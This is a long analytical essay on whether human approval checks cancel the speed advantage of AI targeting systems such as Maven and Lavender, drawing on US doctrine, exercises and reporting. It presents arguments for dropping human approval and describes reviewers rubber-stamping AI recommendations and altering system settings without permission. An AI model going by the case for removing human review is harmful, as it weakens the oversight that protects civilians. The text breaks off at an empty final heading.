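# Do human approval safeguards cancel the military value of AI target generation?

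## How a target is found, approved and struck, and where AI enters

AI target generation is the use of machine-learning software to find things an armed force might attack in satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals. In the United States this software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. The main example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for intelligence and targeting, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Under US doctrine, a person with the authority to do so must approve each strike, and staffs can add checks that take time. Officers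 and analysts disagree about whether such checks, done carefully, cancel the software's advantage.

The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, and that even after it began to give them some help, more than half of its detections were wrong. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing the platform for targeting in 2020. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

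### From satellite image to strike

In an invented case, a satellite photographs about forty vehicles standing in rows in a fenced yard on the edge of a town. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for all the US services, divides what happens next into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, a person or a program notices the vehicles, and the staff sorts them. If they match a target already in the plans, the staff confirms the plan. If they are new and may soon leave, the staff moves to the next step at once. If they are new and staying put, it passes them to the planners. The staff may also need to keep looking. If the yard turns out to belong to a bus company, the staff drops it or puts it on the no-strike list, the register of places that law or orders protect.

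Fixing the yard means establishing what it is and where it is. Staff turn more sensors on it until they have a positive identification (army trucks, say, not buses), coordinates precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of the target window, which is how long the vehicles will stay where a strike can reach them. They then track the vehicles by keeping watch on them. If the trucks drive off and the sensors lose them, the staff will probably have to fix them again, and perhaps find them again.

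The decision to strike is made in the step that doctrine calls "target", the same word it uses for the thing being struck. Operations staff validate the yard by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. They match it to an available aircraft or missile, work out how many weapons are needed, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, keep friendly forces out of the way, and send a recommendation to whoever can approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this "can be time-consuming due to the large number of requirements to satisfy", and let staffs start parts of it during the earlier steps.

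In the engagement that follows approval, a controller passes the order to a crew, who must receive and understand it. People keep checking the target's identity until the weapon lands. In the assess step, analysts check whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and may recommend another strike.

According to the Joint Chiefs, the find, fix, track and assess steps depend mostly on sensors, while the target and engage steps depend on labour, forces and decisions. Software that processes images quickly therefore helps most directly with the work before the decision. How much it helps overall depends on how long each part of the process takes, which varies greatly between kinds of strike.

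### Who does what

Different people do the jobs that contribute to a decision to strike. The table lists these jobs in roughly the order given for planned strikes in the Joint Chiefs' manual and the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), though in practice they overlap.

| Job | What it settles | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What the yard is, what it does for the enemy, where to aim | Intelligence analysts and targeting staff |
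| Vetting | Whether the intelligence is accurate | Intelligence agencies, if the joint commander asks |
| Validation | Whether a strike would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement | A validation board at joint level; the commander in Army units |
| Nomination | Which developed targets go forward for approval | Commanders of the air, land and sea forces, agencies, and staff |
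| Weapon assignment | Which weapon, how many, and what harm to expect around the target | Weapons specialists and staff with training in damage estimates |
| Legal review | Whether the strike is lawful and within the rules | The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, who advises |
| Approval | Whether to strike | The commander, or someone to whom the commander delegates |

Target development is the largest of these jobs. Analysts open an electronic folder for the yard and fill it in stages, from a first identification to the detail a crew needs, including an aimpoint that a certified analyst has measured in three dimensions. The Joint Chiefs also use "nominating" for putting an object forward for development at the start of this work, but the nomination that matters to the dispute over AI comes later, when a finished folder is submitted for approval.

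The Joint Chiefs already make vetting optional because they worry that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take resources away from risky targets. If an agency doubts a target, it informs the commander of the uncertainty, but the commander still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

One army can develop a target and another can approve it. Kraus recounts from Manson's book that in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, each with a time stamp, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 267 of them on its busiest day. American staff did much of the work of finding targets for Ukrainian strikes.

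### Planned targets and fleeting ones

In deliberate targeting, staff plan strikes on targets they know about in advance. They schedule some strikes for a set time and hold others until the target appears, which doctrine calls on-call targets. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find, or find again, during operations and too late for the planning cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. Such a target may already be on a list but not have been selected for that day, or it may have been unknown.

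The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by whether there is time to add the target to a plan, and it warns against equating the first with buildings and the second with vehicles. The vehicle park could be either kind of target. If it is a depot that the enemy has used for years, it belongs in tomorrow's plan. If a supply column has pulled in to refuel, the column is a dynamic target and may be gone within the hour.

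Suppose, for illustration, that the column will stay for sixty minutes and that staff need twenty to find and fix it. Everything else, including flight time, has to fit into the remaining forty. A ten-minute review may fit, but a forty-five-minute review loses the target. For the depot, a forty-five-minute review causes no delay as long as the reviewers finish before the day's orders go out and no queue builds up. The Army's own time scales differ similarly: target development may take weeks to months at joint headquarters and minutes to hours in tactical units. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same diligence in both kinds of targeting, but they accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it.

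Staff plan on-call targets deliberately but strike them dynamically, so the two kinds of targeting overlap. For the most urgent targets, those for which a joint commander will divert aircraft from other missions, the Joint Chiefs advise "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". So when a target window is short, staff can sometimes do part of the thinking before it opens.

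### What the Maven Smart System does at each step

AI is used most at the start of the process. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in pictures, search live satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around what looks like a target. The commercial satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. At the vehicle park, the software would mark and count the trucks, and an analyst would confirm or reject the labels.

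For fixing and tracking, the system puts many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Analysts can see radar, intercepted signals and drone video of the same yard together, where they used to consult separate systems and sometimes paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. He is not a neutral witness, but his complaint explains why the software's builders put so much work into combining data as well as into recognition.

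At the target step, a user who selects the yard can see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to need eight or nine systems to get from identifying a target to acting on it. After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

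Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added later. They let analysts question the data in ordinary words, search documents they have uploaded, and build small tools without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. For the vehicle park, that might mean detecting that the same column refuels there every third night. These tools have run on Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute with the company over limits on the model's use, the Pentagon has been moving in 2026 to bring in other models.

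The different jobs also share a workflow, so a detection can become a proposed target and then a strike request without anyone retyping it into another program. How approval works in that workflow is much less clear. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a target, picks a weapon and orders the strike, with no account of what a separate approver would see or how long they would spend. The CSIS analysts say the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but they offer no measurement of judgement to support this.

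Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel, describes the human steps in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. He fears that reviewers will gradually come to confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it. One officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." These clicks appear to approve the software's conclusions, not the order to fire. But an approver who relies on the target folder also relies on whatever the analyst accepted.

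### What the rules reserve to commanders

The Army makes commanders the "final approval authority" on targeting activities and acceptable risk, and they may delegate or withhold that authority. The joint commander approves the ranked list of targets for each period or delegates the job. When staff expect a strike to harm civilians beyond a set threshold, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs say no commander should decide such a case on a number alone.

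Commanders exercise part of this authority before anyone has found a target. The Army's targeting method has four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In the first, the commander approves a list of the kinds of target that matter most, along with the standards a detection must meet and guidance on how to attack each kind. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, suggests uses for AI in all four steps in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, but he argues that doctrine should name the points at which a human must intervene. The paragraph of *Army Targeting* that makes commanders the final authority sets no minimum time for a decision and no number of reviewers.

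The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not fill that gap. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive also covers only weapon systems. On a plain reading, that excludes a platform that only recommends targets, although General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system.

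The directive's wording may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how a faster process would affect testing and human judgement. A Senate bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not explain that phrase, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

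### Safeguards and military value

Because the rules specify who approves a strike but little about how, commands can add or remove checks of their own. An approval safeguard is any check that people must make between a target's nomination and the strike. Examples include a minimum review time of, say, ten minutes before an approver may pass a target, a second reviewer who examines the imagery separately, and a legal review before the commander decides. Checks made before nomination, such as an analyst confirming a yellow box or a board validating a planned target, are part of target development. In dynamic targeting, which is hurried, validation and legal advice may come after nomination and so count as safeguards. The same check can therefore take up none of the target window in a planned strike and much of it in a dynamic one.

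Human approval checks might reduce the military value of AI target generation, which has four parts. The simplest is more targets struck, which depends on the rate, or how many targets a process handles in an hour or a day. Another is a shorter delay between detecting a target and striking it. The rate can rise without shortening the delay. For example, ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each target clear twenty an hour. Adding ten more reviewers raises that to forty, but each target's review still takes half an hour.

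A force may also want the same output from fewer staff. In Army exercises, about 20 people with Maven matched a wartime cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The last part of military value is a better choice of targets, which is the hardest to measure. The Joint Chiefs warn planners against "simply servicing a list of targets" and want to know how quickly an enemy could replace a loss and what reserves he holds. Destroying forty trucks may halt an advance, or it may hardly matter to an army with thousands more. A review that lowers the rate of strikes could still raise the average value of those that remain if it removes the poorly chosen ones.

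Some argue that careful human checking loses the speed that makes AI target generation worth having, while others argue that most of the gain comes from preparing targets, so approval can stay slow and careful.

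## The argument that human checks defeat machine speed

Several officers, officials and company executives have made parts of the case that careful checking wastes the technology. Put together, their claims form an argument with four premises:

1. AI target generation is valuable because it is fast.
2. A process runs no faster than its slowest step.
3. Once AI has sped up the other steps, human approval is the slowest.
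4. An enemy may drop human approval.

The conclusion is that a force which keeps careful checks gives away the advantage it gained from AI.

The slowest step limits how many targets can be processed in a given time, but the delay for any one target is the sum of all the steps. The claim about the enemy is a prediction. Most of the disagreement is over whether AI targeting is valuable because of its speed and whether approval remains the slow step. Even if the premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because approval can become the slowest step while the whole process still gets much faster. If AI cut six hours of target development to ten minutes, a half-hour approval would become the slowest step, but the strike would still come almost six hours sooner. The conclusion follows only if approval uses up most of the time that AI saves.

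### Who makes the argument

The fullest version of this argument is an opinion essay that The Cipher Brief, a national security website, published in May 2026. The author starts from the OODA loop, a military model in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to finish the cycle before its opponent. AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, the author writes, but not the time a person takes to decide, which makes the human "the limitation". The author adds that if reviewers redo the AI's work, there was little point in using the AI, and if they don't, there is little point in having reviewers.

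Most of the author's evidence comes from computer security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. These figures are a good reason to let software install some repairs without waiting for a person. They are weaker evidence about air strikes, since a bad repair, unlike a strike, can usually be undone, and hackers' speed has no bearing on how long a column of trucks stays in a yard. The author concedes part of this, calling lethal strikes a harder case and denying that the essay argues for autonomy across the board.

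Y.S. (2021), an Israeli officer, had described the same bottleneck five years earlier in *The Human-Machine Team*. Reporters for +972 Magazine, whose investigation AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) excerpts, confirmed that Y.S. was Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Sariel imagined a war in 2035 against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, which hides its rocket launchers among civilian homes. He wanted 80,000 targets ready before the war and 1,500 new ones each day during it. He estimated that the first batch alone would take thousands of analysts several years, and that within weeks or months the military would no longer know which targets still mattered.

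Sariel describes a "human bottleneck" in both locating and approving targets, and adds two more bottlenecks, in processing data and in connecting the intelligence staff to the units that fire. But nearly all the reasons he gives in that passage concern producing targets, and he gives approval only half a sentence. He also does not propose removing people. He wants teams of people and machines that reach "mutual decisions", which leaves open who would prevail if the two disagreed. His book is good evidence that Israeli planners worried early about a shortage of targets, but weak evidence that approval was what held them back.

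Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes a commercial version of this argument. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, quotes him telling a company event that "This is a have, have-not world". Karp also argued that an adversary becomes obsolete once a system cuts the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it, from hours to seconds. A sequence that lasts seconds leaves no time for a ten-minute review. But Karp sells the system, and few people can check what he says about it. A heise online reporter at another Palantir conference wrote in *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* that how the software works in real use remains secret to outsiders.

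The secretary of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wrote that "speed wins" in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January, and he ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered monthly reports on cycle times for seven leading projects, one of which is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute.

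People who want faster approval can quote these lines, but the secretary is listing obstacles to adopting software: data sharing, security authorisations, testing, contracting and hiring. Nothing in the strategy concerns who approves a strike or how long the decision should take. The strategy also doesn't define "alignment", which might mean how faithfully a model does what its users intend or how far different offices agree. Still, project leaders who must report on cycle times every month have a reason to scrutinise any step that takes time, including human review.

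The Army's goal for targeting speed counts dismissed targets as well as chosen ones, so human checks that reject targets don't necessarily work against it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, reports that in 2024 Army leaders hoped firing units would use the system to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. A force that examined 1,000 nominations in an hour and rejected 700 would meet that goal.

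The time available for each decision depends on how many people share the work. If the twenty people in the Corps's exercise cell had to make all 1,000 decisions and spent the whole hour on them, each would have 72 seconds per target. Two hundred people in many units would have twelve minutes each. We therefore can't tell from the goal alone whether there is time for careful review. The Army also wants high-quality decisions and counts refusals among them, so the goal is an odd argument for having people decide less.

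### Is speed the only value?

Some evidence supports the claim that armies want these systems for their speed. Probasco interviewed people who built and used the Corps's system and found that General Erik Kurilla, who championed it, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether they met software milestones. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, says the Israeli military's use of AI there appeared to have been more about speed than accuracy. It adds that nobody could fully test the reports of this use without access to the military's own systems.

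However, a tool's value is separate from how an army chooses to use it. The Corps's small exercise cell, for instance, saved so much labour that the gain would be large even if it struck no target sooner. A commander can use the saved labour to speed up operations, but can also assign some of the freed staff to review targets, so that the software that put pressure on the checks also helps to staff them.

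AI may also improve the choice of targets. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) lists accuracy and efficiency beside speed among the benefits that AI promises in war. It argues that a system could flag protected civilian buildings faster and more accurately than officers can, if people program it and use it well. Sariel, who worries more than most about pace, wanted something similar. His 80,000 targets were to come with up-to-date knowledge of whether fighters were at each launcher and when a strike would spare civilians. Without that knowledge, even a quickly produced list would have been much less useful to him.

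Those who equate value with speed can reasonably reply that a correct identification is worthless if the launcher has gone by the time anyone acts on it. They are right that for fleeting targets the other gains all depend on acting in time, so the first premise is roughly true of dynamic targeting when target windows are short. But in deliberate targeting, where the staff knows that the depot will still be there tomorrow, saving an hour may have no military value, and taking an extra hour to find out that the depot is empty saves a bomb and a sortie.

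### What makes approval slow

The third premise is that approval stays slow when everything else speeds up. That depends on why approval is slow now. A decision can take a long time because it is hard or because the paperwork hasn't reached the person making it.

The best evidence on this comes from the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Gary Beckett, an Air Force Reserve officer, interviewed five Air Force and Army officers who had seen deliberate targeting there firsthand. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, reports that the process fell behind even in a low-intensity war, and that one officer waited weeks for US Central Command to approve the choice of weapons. He attributes the delays to too few people to process the intelligence, too few drones and other sensors, and repeated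 vetting of the same targets.

The shortages of analysts and sensors affected target development, which comes before anyone asks for approval. The repeated vetting is closer to what the third premise describes, but it involved many offices rather than one person thinking for a long time. Two years into the campaign, a target still passed through at least seven bodies. Separate offices reviewed the intelligence, matched weapons to targets and estimated the likely harm to civilians, and then other offices did the same work again. In the early months, staff at Central Command, nearly 7,000 miles from Baghdad, did the vetting. A strike cell eventually devised a procedure called "Planned Dynamic" to get around the doctrine, and it carried out some strikes within three hours.

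That is a big improvement without any AI, and it suggests that much of the delay came from routing targets rather than weighing them. But five interviews are a small sample, and Beckett was arguing for more automation. The interviews concern pace, so they do not establish whether the three-hour strikes went wrong more often than the slow ones. Some of the seven bodies were also doing more than paperwork. Allied governments wanted their own say over strikes carried out in their name, and American officials needed Iraqi agreement. Software that sends files to foreign ministries instantly does not remove the need for their agreement.

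Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, similarly told Bloomberg TV that targeting is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Probasco also found that without Maven the work is manual, inefficient and open to error at every stage, including seeking and granting permission. If part of the approval time is spent assembling a request and passing it between systems, software can shorten approval without giving anyone less time to think.

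A supporter of the third premise can reply that as software removes the delays caused by scattered data and repeated forms, more of the remaining delay comes from the person who has to decide. Something like this is already visible. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, understands from conversations with company representatives that Palantir can automate parts of its platform until a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave approval on a phone or tablet. When the other steps are automated, the human step is the slowest almost by definition.

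How long human review takes depends on what the reviewer has to check. Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, a common case that the dilemma in The Cipher Brief leaves out. Software may have searched thousands of square miles of imagery to find forty vehicles in a yard, but a reviewer needs only a few recent pictures of the yard to tell whether they are army trucks or buses. That check is useful even though it doesn't repeat the software's search.

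The same shortcut is not available for every target, and the dilemma is much stronger for people on a list than for vehicles in a yard. The software might nominate a man as a fighter because of patterns in his phone calls and movements over several months. No single picture can confirm that he is one, so a reviewer has to go back through much of the data to test the conclusion. The essay's example of AI targeting is of this kind, since its list draws on intercepted signals and records of people's daily movements. For such targets, the essay is probably right that a quick review amounts to a "sanity check", which can catch gross mistakes but cannot show that the reasoning was sound.

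The author's main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israeli intelligence officers reportedly used to mark people in Gaza for attack. Reporters for +972 Magazine and Local Call found that operators under pressure to keep up the pace approved names they could not properly verify. The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account, saying that operational commanders, never analysts or software, approve strikes and that its procedures require an individual assessment of each one. Both accounts could be true if the assessments took place but were very brief.

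### When targets arrive faster than people can judge them

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, use a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy* to show what people do in that position. Lucy and Ethel have to wrap chocolates as they pass on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through, and orders the belt to go faster.

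Hill and Gerras expect something similar from officers in a high-intensity war. Sensors and drones will multiply, decisions will become quicker and more complicated, and requests will pile up for each person who has to approve them. Overloaded people can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help will be hard to find because their colleagues will be overloaded too, and soldiers do not readily give up, so they will improvise.

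Officers may improvise by bundling decisions, approving forty targets as a single package and losing sight of what is in it, or by accepting whatever the AI recommends. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for instance by marking urgent decisions as routine, extending deadlines, hiding detail from the screen or letting the software handle more cases alone. Each shortcut clears the queue for a while but passes an unseen risk to other units, which act on a decision that no one really made, although a person officially remains in charge. Because the parts of such a system depend closely on each other, a small error can spread before anyone notices it.

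The essay is a prediction based on slight evidence. Hill and Gerras rely on what psychologists know about stress and on the published testimony of Lavender's users, one of whom recalled giving each target 20 seconds, but they did not observe targeting staff or run an experiment on them. They also cite research in which people judged job applicants as less capable of complex thought and feeling when told that an algorithm had picked the applicants, which may or may not carry over to targeting. The prediction is still plausible because it assumes only that the staff are tired and conscientious and have more work than time, which is not unusual.

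Hill and Gerras conclude that machines which kill without human approval are "probably inevitable", though they say they take no pleasure in it. If approval under pressure becomes a reflex, it takes time and protects nobody, so a force might as well drop it. The Cipher Brief essay describes the same danger as the worst of both options, but it offers two remedies. A force can admit that the machine is deciding and build its controls around that fact, or it can slow the system or narrow its scope until a person can review the output.

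The prediction therefore supports opposite policies, and the choice between them depends on who controls the pace. Hill and Gerras assume that decision-makers cannot slow it. That is reasonable for a ship's crew facing a salvo of incoming missiles, since the enemy sets the pace and failing to decide may sink the ship. In AI target generation, however, the attacker's own software fills the queue, and the attacker's commanders can decide how many nominations each reviewer receives. They can also add reviewers before the war, when help is easier to find than in the middle of a battle. A nominated target that nobody reviews need not be struck, and the attacker then gives up whatever the strike would have achieved. Rejected targets also count toward the Army's own goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

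The supervisor also made a mistake when she judged the line by the only thing she could see, and a commander who watches cycle times can do the same. Average approval time falls when reviewers receive better files, but it also falls when they stop reading them. Commanders cannot tell which has happened from measures such as the Pentagon's new cycle-time reports unless someone also records how often reviewers reject a target and how often those rejections are right.

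Commanders can limit the number of nominations, but a mobile launcher may leave before a reviewer finishes the file. When a target will move within minutes, the enemy determines how much time there is for review, so Hill and Gerras's argument still largely holds.

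## The argument that the gains come from preparing targets

People who make the rival argument accept that approval takes time and don't seek to speed it up. They say that most of the delay, and most of the staff, used to go into finding objects and gathering data about them. Because software now does much of this work before anyone asks for approval, they argue, a force can give its approvers time to think and still keep most of the gain. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, made a similar case in a March 2026 post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He promised that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and added that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Katrina Manson similarly says in an NPR interview that Claude can help with "everything short of sign-off" (Mosley, *America's first AI-fueled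 war is unfolding right now in Iran*, 2026).

There is fairly good evidence that preparing targets took most of the time, but much less evidence that software prepares them well enough for an approver to rely on the result.

### Where the time went

The most striking claim about the old way of working is Drew Cukor's estimate that intelligence staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering information and 3 percent analyzing it. He gave the figures from memory in a March 2026 interview, nine years after he began running the project meant to fix the problem, so it is safer to read 97 percent as "nearly all" than as a measurement. The estimate covers only intelligence staff, whose gathering and analysis are both part of target development, so it doesn't show how long approvers took.

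Taken literally, it also limits what faster gathering can achieve. Suppose gathering takes 97 of the 100 hours a job requires. If software makes gathering ten times faster, the job takes 12.7 hours, which is about eight times faster overall. If software eliminates gathering, the job takes three hours, which is about 33 times faster and the most that improving gathering alone can achieve.

CSIS cites an unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models. The official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold increase. If the two multiply, targeting became fifty times faster, which is more than Cukor's split allows. One of the numbers may be imprecise, since neither comes with a published measurement. Or software may also have taken over much of the analysis,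 the step in which someone works out, for example, whether the trucks in a yard are army trucks.

Such multiples also depend on the baseline. CSIS says the thousand targets of the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven, while Mosley says the same day was nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war.

Cameron Stanley's remark about eight or nine systems is easier to believe because it describes a routine in which staff moved each detection by hand from one program to the next. He heads the office that took charge of Maven under the March 2026 order, so he has a reason to praise it, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe similar practices in planned air strikes. The US process for planning a day of air attacks nominally takes 72 hours. Staff spend about 24 of those hours developing and nominating targets, mostly in Excel and PowerPoint, and different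 commands often hold different versions of the same list. If one command moves a building to the no-strike list while another is still working from yesterday's version, the second may bomb it. A shared system would save time and prevent such mistakes.

The same timetable complicates the argument, though. The target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly, so half of the 72 hours comes after nomination. Planners use that time to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and a tanker, and then to write the orders. Much of this is scheduling, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare to the work of FedEx. The job now takes 12 to 18 hours. They think software could produce the schedule in minutes and leave a few hours for people to review it, but no such system exists yet. If they are right, much of the time AI can save in planned air strikes lies between nomination and strike,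 but nobody spends that time deciding whether to attack. Cutting review alone would probably leave most of the 72 hours in place.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters most often cite evidence from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Units practised the whole sequence from finding targets to shooting, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. According to Probasco, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was supported by more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

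If the comparison is sound, it strongly supports the rival argument, because the Corps did the work with a hundredth of the staff while keeping human approval. In the exercises, the software sent each strike request up the chain of command, where people granted or refused it.

The strength of this argument depends on what "performance" means, which Probasco does not define. The Corps may have matched the number of targets per hour, the delay from detection to shot, or the share of shots that hit the right thing, and a cell could match the 2003 record on one of these and fall well short on another. She also gives no error rates for either cell. Her team interviewed members of the Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They were studying how the Corps built the software, so they had little reason to audit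 its targeting, and many of the people they interviewed had built or championed the system.

An exercise is also easier than a war, because practice targets don't shoot back and no families live beside them. The figure of 20 leaves out outside help. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, soldiers went to the developers to improve it. A unit that had lost contact with those engineers might need a larger cell.

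Reports from operations in the same period are less favorable. Manson says that a senior commander who was using Maven in 2023 graded it C-plus. Early in the war in Ukraine, computer vision trained on images of Middle Eastern desert did poorly at finding Russian tanks in snow, and the display often lagged by eight seconds. The software got better at preparing targets in Ukraine only after engineers gathered new pictures from the war and retrained the models, sometimes overnight.

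### What the Air Force experiments measured

The US Air Force has published better numbers, because it tested people and software on the same problems. In July 2025, as part of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, six company teams and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. They watched crews do the job unaided, wrote software over two weeks, and then compared crews with and without it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though the organisers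 say that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent.

In September 2025 the Air Force set the harder task of drawing up whole plans of action for problems such as an air strike or the protection of a drifting Navy ship. According to the official results in Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable.

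Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, put the crews under stress, and replaced their usual classified networks with unclassified stand-ins. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, which the people, unlike the computers, tended to forget. The company behind the 97 percent tool had first reformatted all the data by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use, and that drawing up plans is one of 13 steps. The crews would probably have done better than 48 percent on familiar problems with their own equipment.

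Both experiments started with a problem that someone had already set, so they are evidence that software speeds up the work before a decision, but not that it finds or identifies targets well. The published results also don't show how long a commander needs to choose among 300 options. A year after the weapon-matching test, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still thought AI tools were unlikely to choose weapons reliably without experienced planners.

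Few results from 2026 are available so far. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as saying that his team was still analysing a larger experiment from May and that early trends resembled the previous ones. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, in the Turkish business daily Ekonomim, reports that staff from one squadron found they could complete a tasking process five or six times in the 50 to 60 minutes it used to take. That is about ten minutes each, but the article does not report how many of the results were right.

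### Why cheap prediction makes judgement scarce

Supporters of careful approval can also draw on Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), who argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as machines make prediction easier, the things people need to use predictions become more valuable, above all good data and clear judgement. Prediction here includes any informed guess about something unknown, such as whether the shapes in a satellite picture are army trucks. Judgement means deciding what matters and what to do about it. In their example, from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine can predict rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of an umbrella.

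By ordinary economic reasoning, when one of two things that people use together gets cheaper, they use more of it and want more of the other. If software flags a thousand vehicle parks a day where analysts used to find ten, a commander has a thousand decisions to make about whether destroying the trucks is worth a missile and the risk to people nearby. Each hour of good judgement then becomes more valuable, and a force that dismisses reviewers because its software has improved will make its shortage of judgement worse.

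Someone who wants quicker approval can accept all of this. A shortage of judgement would also slow the process and produce the overloaded officers whom Hill and Gerras imagine. The theory is a good reason to train more people to judge targets, but it doesn't establish how many minutes each target deserves.

People can also exercise judgement while targets are being prepared, long before the approval. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that firms such as Amazon and FedEx benefited from AI because they made deliberate choices about what to predict and what to do with the predictions. The Air Force's planning tools took account of risk, fuel and time, and somebody had to decide how much weight to give each. An approver who sees only the finished plan may never learn what that person decided. Armies also have worse data than these firms, as the trouble with snow in Ukraine showed, so these early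 choices are more likely to go wrong in war.

### Errors that enter before approval

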